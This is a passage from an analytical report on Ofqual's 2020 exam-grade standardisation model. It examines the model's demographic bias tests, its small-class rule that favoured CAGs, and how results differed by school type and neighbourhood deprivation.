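Y is the centre's prediction error, the predicted percentage reaching a grade minus the actual percentage. A positive value means the model predicted too high a percentage. X includes the shares of students who were girls, were white, were eligible for free school meals, had special educational needs or spoke English as an additional language. It also includes a measure of neighbourhood deprivation and two combinations, white girls and white students on free school meals. Z controls for the size of the entry and average prior attainment. β is the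 change in the error, in percentage points, associated with a one-percentage-point increase in a group's share.

Most of the effects were tiny. In GCSE English language, each additional percentage point of girls at a centre was associated with the model under-predicting the share of students at grade 4 or above by 0.08 percentage points. Ofqual calculated that this error would exceed one point at about 8% of centres. If the same relationship held at an all-girls school, where the share of girls is 52 points above the average, the under-prediction would be about four points.

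The largest effect Ofqual reported was in GCSE history, where a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of students who were white and on free school meals was associated with a 1.6-point over-prediction at grade 4. But the same regression has a coefficient of −0.14 for all students on free school meals, which nearly cancels out the effect for white students. Ofqual's summary omits the estimate for students on free school meals from other ethnic groups, which suggests an under-prediction of about 1.4 points for every 10-point increase in their share.

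Ofqual also compared the changes the model predicted between 2018 and 2019 with the actual changes. When a centre's share of girls rose by 20 percentage points, the model predicted a rise of 1.2 points in the share of English language grades at 4 or above, but the actual rise was 2.4. Ofqual took the smaller predicted change as a sign that the model would not widen gaps. However, a model built on averages of past results will usually change less than real results, and here it underestimated a real improvement by half.

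Ofqual chose standard DCP because the model's errors depended less on student make-up than those of DCP Modified in almost every comparison. The standard version was between 0.1 and 1.7 points less accurate than DCP Modified in the eight subjects of the first comparison.

The 2019 test was too limited to justify Ofqual's conclusion that the approach had "been proven not to differentially advantage or disadvantage" any demographic or socio-economic group. It covered eight subjects, and the English language regression included 2,981 centres, compared with 5,351 in the accuracy analysis by centre size. It also ranked students by their actual exam results, so it could not have shown whether teachers tended to rank some groups of students too low.

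Ofqual did not list type of school among its variables, so the regression did not compare private schools with state schools or sixth-form colleges. The tested model also left out the small-class rule, under which some students would keep their teachers' more generous grades, so the test could not show whether that rule favoured schools with small classes.

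## Small classes and the results by type of school

The model relied on past results, which are a poor guide when a class is tiny. If three students take A-level Latin, each one's grade makes up a third of the results, and the next year's three may perform quite differently. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' centre assessment grades (CAGs) in small classes, and used them unadjusted in the smallest.

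### How the rule worked

A prediction can be unreliable because few students are taking the subject now or because few took it before. Ofqual combined the two numbers in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller one:

**H = 1 ÷ (0.5/current entry + 0.5/historical entry)**

The current entry is the number of students taking the subject at the centre in 2020. The historical entry is the number of students in the past results that the model used, and it seems to be the total for all the years. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* doesn't say so outright, but its tables show fewer small classes when Ofqual uses three years of data instead of one, which fits a total rather than a yearly average. H can't be more than twice the smaller entry, so a class of three never has an H above 6, however many students took the subject in the past.

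If H was below 5, students received their CAGs. If it was above 15, the model's prediction, P, decided the spread of grades alone. In between, the boards blended the two:

**Blended share = w × share from CAGs + (1 − w) × P, where w = (15 − H)/10**

For a centre with 8 students now and 24 over the previous three years, H is 1 ÷ (0.0625 + 0.0208), or 12, so the CAGs have a weight of 30%. If the teacher put six of the eight students (75%) at B or better and the model predicts 50%, the blend is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 50, or 57.5%. That is 4.6 students, which rounds to five, one more than the model alone would give.

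The thresholds apply to H, which equals the class size for a class of constant size with one year of history. With three years of history, a constant class of n students has an H of 1.5n. The CAGs then stood only in classes of three or fewer, had some weight in classes of four to nine, and had none in classes of ten or more. Noden, Rutherford and colleagues describe the thresholds as class sizes in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study of students whose calculated grades fell below their CAGs. That description is right for the one-year case but not for the three-year case.

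A centre with no past results in a subject had an H of 0, so its students kept their CAGs. Ofqual considered using the national spread of grades for these centres, or the spread at similar centres, but then a centre with no past students would have been treated very differently from a centre with one.

### Where Ofqual drew the line

Ofqual had another formula, from Tom Benton of Cambridge Assessment, which gave the CAGs a weight of 6/(H + 6). This weight falls as classes grow but never reaches zero. It is 55% when H is 5, 29% when H is 15, and 12% when H is 45, the value for an A-level class that has 30 students every year. Ofqual wanted statistics alone to decide grades in larger classes, so it would have had to cut the curve off somewhere, and centres on either side of the cut would have been treated noticeably differently. It replaced the curve with the straight-line taper, though it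 called the curve "more theoretically grounded". Ignoring the CAGs completely in a class of 30 was therefore a policy choice, since there was a statistical case for giving them a small weight.

In a technical note for Ofqual, Mike Cresswell asked how small a class must be before nobody could be 95% confident that a gap between CAGs and predicted grades came from biased CAGs rather than chance. This was a reason to set the class-size thresholds high. But Ofqual expected the CAGs to be generous and wanted to treat as many students as possible in the same way, which were reasons to set the thresholds low.

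Ofqual tested three pairs of thresholds on 2019 data. There were no centre assessment grades (CAGs) for that year, so it simulated generous ones by moving 30% of the students at each grade up to the next. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 0.43 percentage points with thresholds of 1 and 10, by 0.89 points with 5 and 15, and by 1.51 points with 10 and 20. Ofqual chose 5 and 15.

The rule mattered far more at A level than at GCSE. Based on 2019 entries, 18.5% of A-level students were at centres where H for their subject was 15 or less, and another 2.0% were at centres with no past results in that subject. In GCSE English language, English literature and maths, the first subjects to be reformed, the equivalent figures were 0.8% and 0.9%.

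Ofqual could have cancelled out the expected rise by lowering grades in larger classes until the national totals matched the prediction. It decided against this because students in those classes would have received lower grades than the evidence supported, to make up for generous teachers in small classes. The two groups were still not treated equally, because Ofqual did not standardise grades in small classes. It accepted that it could neither measure nor control the advantage some small classes would gain, even though fairness between that year's students was its main reason for adjusting CAGs.

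The advantage was larger than the simulation had suggested. Across the 44 A levels with national predictions, results at A or above averaged about 2.1 points over prediction, weighted by the number of students in each subject. The effect was concentrated in subjects with small classes. In psychology, the model alone determined the grades at 71.2% of centres offering the subject, and results at A or above were 0.5 points over prediction. In German, it did so at 2.1% of centres, and results were 15.8 points over prediction, compared with 5.0 points in the simulation.

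Students who took both maths and further maths show the effect well, because further maths classes are usually much smaller. In 2019, 26.5% of these students got the same grade in both subjects and 0.2% did better in further maths. Under the 2020 calculation the figures were 39.5% and 3.1%.

### How many grades the model lowered

The calculation left 58.7% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted unchanged, raised 2.2% and lowered 39.1%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but 3.3% of all entries fell by two grades and 0.2% by three or more. The national share at A or above was 27.6%, about ten percentage points lower than under the CAGs and 2.4 points higher than in 2019.

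Most students take three A levels. According to the table that Ofqual published in December 2020, about 70% of students had at least one calculated grade that differed from the CAG, and the calculated grade was nearly always lower. Noden and colleagues found that 10.3% of 18-year-olds lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. Of the entries that teachers had graded E, 28% came out ungraded.

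### Independent schools, state schools and colleges

The argument over who had lost out was mostly about two measures. One is the change in a group's results since 2019, which shows whether the group did better or worse than its predecessors. The other is the gap between its CAGs and its calculated grades, which also depends on how generous its teachers were. A college can have a typical number of grades lowered from its CAGs and still see its results stay flat while results elsewhere rise.

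The table gives both measures for A levels, from Ofqual's December figures, and the share of entries in classes small enough to keep their CAGs outright. "Other" includes tutorial colleges, special schools and prisons.

| | A or above, 2019 (%) | A or above, calculated 2020 (%) | Change (points) | Change at A* (points) | Entries with a lowered CAG (%) | Entries in exempt classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
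| Independent schools | 43.3 | 48.7 | +5.4 | +3.4 | 33.8 | 8.3 |
| Secondary moderns | 16.4 | 19.5 | +3.1 | +0.7 | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Free schools | 26.2 | 29.0 | +2.8 | +1.9 | 38.9 | 17.3 |
| Comprehensives | 19.5 | 22.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 | 41.2 | 5.4 |
| Academies | 23.1 | 25.4 | +2.3 | +1.0 | 39.7 | 4.4 |
| Further education colleges | 12.3 | 13.7 | +1.5 | +0.4 | 45.6 | 5.9 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0 | 37.3 | +1.3 | +1.3 | 39.1 | 1.9 |
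| Tertiary colleges | 20.4 | 21.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | 34.7 | 0.9 |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9 | 22.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | 39.8 | 0.6 |
| Other | 21.2 | 29.4 | +8.2 | +3.0 | 38.1 | 23.1 |

On results day, Ofqual had put the rise at independent schools at 4.7 points, using only centres with entries in all three years from 2018 to 2020. By either measure, the rise was about twice that at comprehensives or academies. Relative to 2019, however, the increase was similar at independent schools (12%) and comprehensives (14%), because comprehensives started from a much lower base. The percentage-point rise matters more for university admissions because it counts the extra top grades, which came to more than five per 100 entries at independent schools and fewer than three at comprehensives.

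Sixth-form colleges did badly on either calculation. Their results hardly changed in a year when national results rose. The model lowered 39.8% of their CAGs, almost exactly the national average, so the rate of reductions alone did not reveal the problem.

Using 2019 as the baseline also makes the model look better, because results that year were weaker than in 2018 for nearly every type of centre. In the August figures, 48.6% of independent-school grades were at A or above, 3.8 percentage points higher than the average for 2018 and 2019. The share at comprehensives was 1.3 points above their two-year average. The share at colleges, which Ofqual grouped together in August, was slightly below theirs.

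### How much the small-class rule explains

In August, Ofqual said that the differences between types of centre resembled those in a typical year. But the changes at the five main types of centre had ranged from −1.9 to −1.1 points between 2018 and 2019, whereas in 2020 they ranged from +0.3 to +4.7. In December, Ofqual attributed the differences primarily to small classes.

The second account is more convincing, and a comparison with selective state schools supports it. These schools also get many top grades, so they have many students near the A boundary, but few of their classes were exempt and their results rose by only 1.3 points.

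The effect can only be estimated roughly. At independent schools, the share of grades at A or above was about 12 percentage points higher in the grades students eventually received, nearly all of them CAGs, than in the calculated grades. If the exempt classes would have lost the same amount, exempting 8.3% of entries added about one point to independent schools' results (8.3% of 12). The same calculation for sixth-form colleges gives less than a tenth of a point. Exemption alone therefore explains about one of the five points between the two.

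The taper adds to this, but Ofqual's breakdown by type of school covers only the fully exempt classes. Based on 2019 entries, about 5% of students nationally would have kept their CAGs outright, and another 15.5% would have been in the taper, where CAGs had an average weight of roughly half. The taper would then have raised results by about one and a half times as much as the exemption. If the same ratio held at independent schools, the exemption and taper together raised their results by about 2.5 points, a little under half of the increase.

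Some of the rest may be due to recovery from a weak 2019, and more may be due to changes in the students or their subjects. Free schools had twice the share of exempt entries that independent schools had but about half the rise, so class size alone is not a reliable explanation.

Ofqual didn't design the rule to favour private schools, and leaving tiny classes to the model would have produced some absurd grades. But Ofqual simulated the rule's effect by subject and not by type of school. It could have checked the effect by type of school in advance, because the entry data used in the calculation recorded each centre's type.

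### Two meanings of bias

The dispute over poorer students was about the same two measures. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divided A-level students into three roughly equal groups by neighbourhood deprivation. The figures below are in percentage points, and the gap is the calculated result minus the CAG result.

| | Change since 2019, A or above | Gap from CAGs, A or above | Change since 2019, C or above | Gap from CAGs, C or above |
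|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | +0.99 | −10.39 | +1.96 | −10.42 |
| Middle | +0.62 | −11.15 | +0.99 | −9.49 |
| Least deprived | +0.73 | −11.44 | +0.67 | −8.34 |

Critics pointed to the last column. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) reported that the model had lowered a larger share of the poorest students than of the richest from a C or above to below a C. On this view, a process is biased if it lowers one group's grades more than another's. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) set the same figures beside Ofqual's statement that there was "simply no evidence of systematic bias".

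Ofqual defined bias as a widening of the gaps between groups compared with earlier exam results. By that definition the poorest students had done well, because their share of grades at C or above had risen more than any other group's. Ofqual explained the larger reductions for these students by citing research that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more. Students with lower results also have more room for overestimation. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) noted that the reductions at A and A* were larger for better-off students.

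Both sides' figures were correct. The critics' measure assumes that students deserved their CAGs, which is hard to defend given how generous the CAGs were. Ofqual's measure can't detect any unfairness already present in past exam results.

Ofqual's main test was a regression on more than a million entries from 2018 to 2020 in ten popular A levels. It estimated how far each group's grades differed from those of students with the same prior attainment and otherwise similar backgrounds, and whether that difference changed in 2020. Ofqual highlighted a change only if it had a standardised effect size of at least 0.1, a little over a tenth of a grade. The only change that large was the disappearance of boys' lead over similar girls, which had been 0.11 of a grade in 2019. Ofqual (2020) later found the same narrowing in the CAGs and the final grades, so the model was probably not the cause.

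Some changes below the threshold went against disadvantaged students. Students receiving support for special educational needs without a formal statement lost 0.09 of a grade relative to similar students. Without controls, the gap at A or above between students eligible for free school meals and other students grew from 6.1 to 7.1 points, though it had been 6.8 in 2018. These changes were small, and Ofqual reasonably saw most of them as ordinary variation.

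A more serious weakness is that the analysis could not settle the question about schools. The regression did not include type of centre. About 16% of entries lacked data on the student's social background, and Noden and colleagues report that these data were missing for more than 40% of students at independent schools and at sixth-form colleges, the two groups whose results diverged most. The analysis also excluded maths and any subject that a centre had not entered in all three years. Among the remaining entries, the share at A or above rose by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 nationally, so the analysis seems to have missed much of the rise it needed to explain.

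Noden and colleagues also examined which students were most likely to lose three or more grades in total. After allowing for centre and subject, they found no link with social background, special educational needs or the language spoken at home. Girls and Asian students had a slightly higher risk, by one to two percentage points. This is good evidence that teachers' rankings did not systematically push poorer students to the bottom of each grade. But allowing for centre removes any disadvantage that came from attending a particular school, which was many critics' complaint.

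### The grades students finally received

Restoring the CAGs increased the advantage of independent schools at the top grades. The table shows their lead at A or above, in percentage points.

| Independent schools' lead over | 2019 | Calculated grades | Final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies | 20.2 | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| Comprehensives | 23.8 | 26.6 | 27.7 |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.4 | 26.7 | 28.9 |

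Most of the widening was already present in the calculated grades. At C or above, however, independent schools' lead over academies was 12.5 points in 2019, 12.8 in the calculated grades and only 8.7 in the final ones. Ofqual suggested that the patterns differ because generous grading lifts students over whichever boundary they are near, which is more often the A boundary at an independent school and a lower one at a further education college.

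Some types of centre may still have graded more generously than others. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* investigated how the characteristics of centres and subjects were related to grades, because earlier work had concentrated on students' backgrounds.

The change had a similar effect on the gap between rich and poor neighbourhoods. At A or above, the least deprived third of students were 7.6 points ahead of the most deprived third in 2019, 7.3 ahead in the calculated grades and 8.4 ahead in the CAGs. At C or above, the lead was 7.7 points in 2019, 6.4 in the calculated grades and 4.3 in the CAGs. Ofqual's fuller study of students' backgrounds, summarised in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), likewise found that the calculated grades would have kept the gaps between groups closer to those of earlier years than either the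 CAGs or the final grades did.
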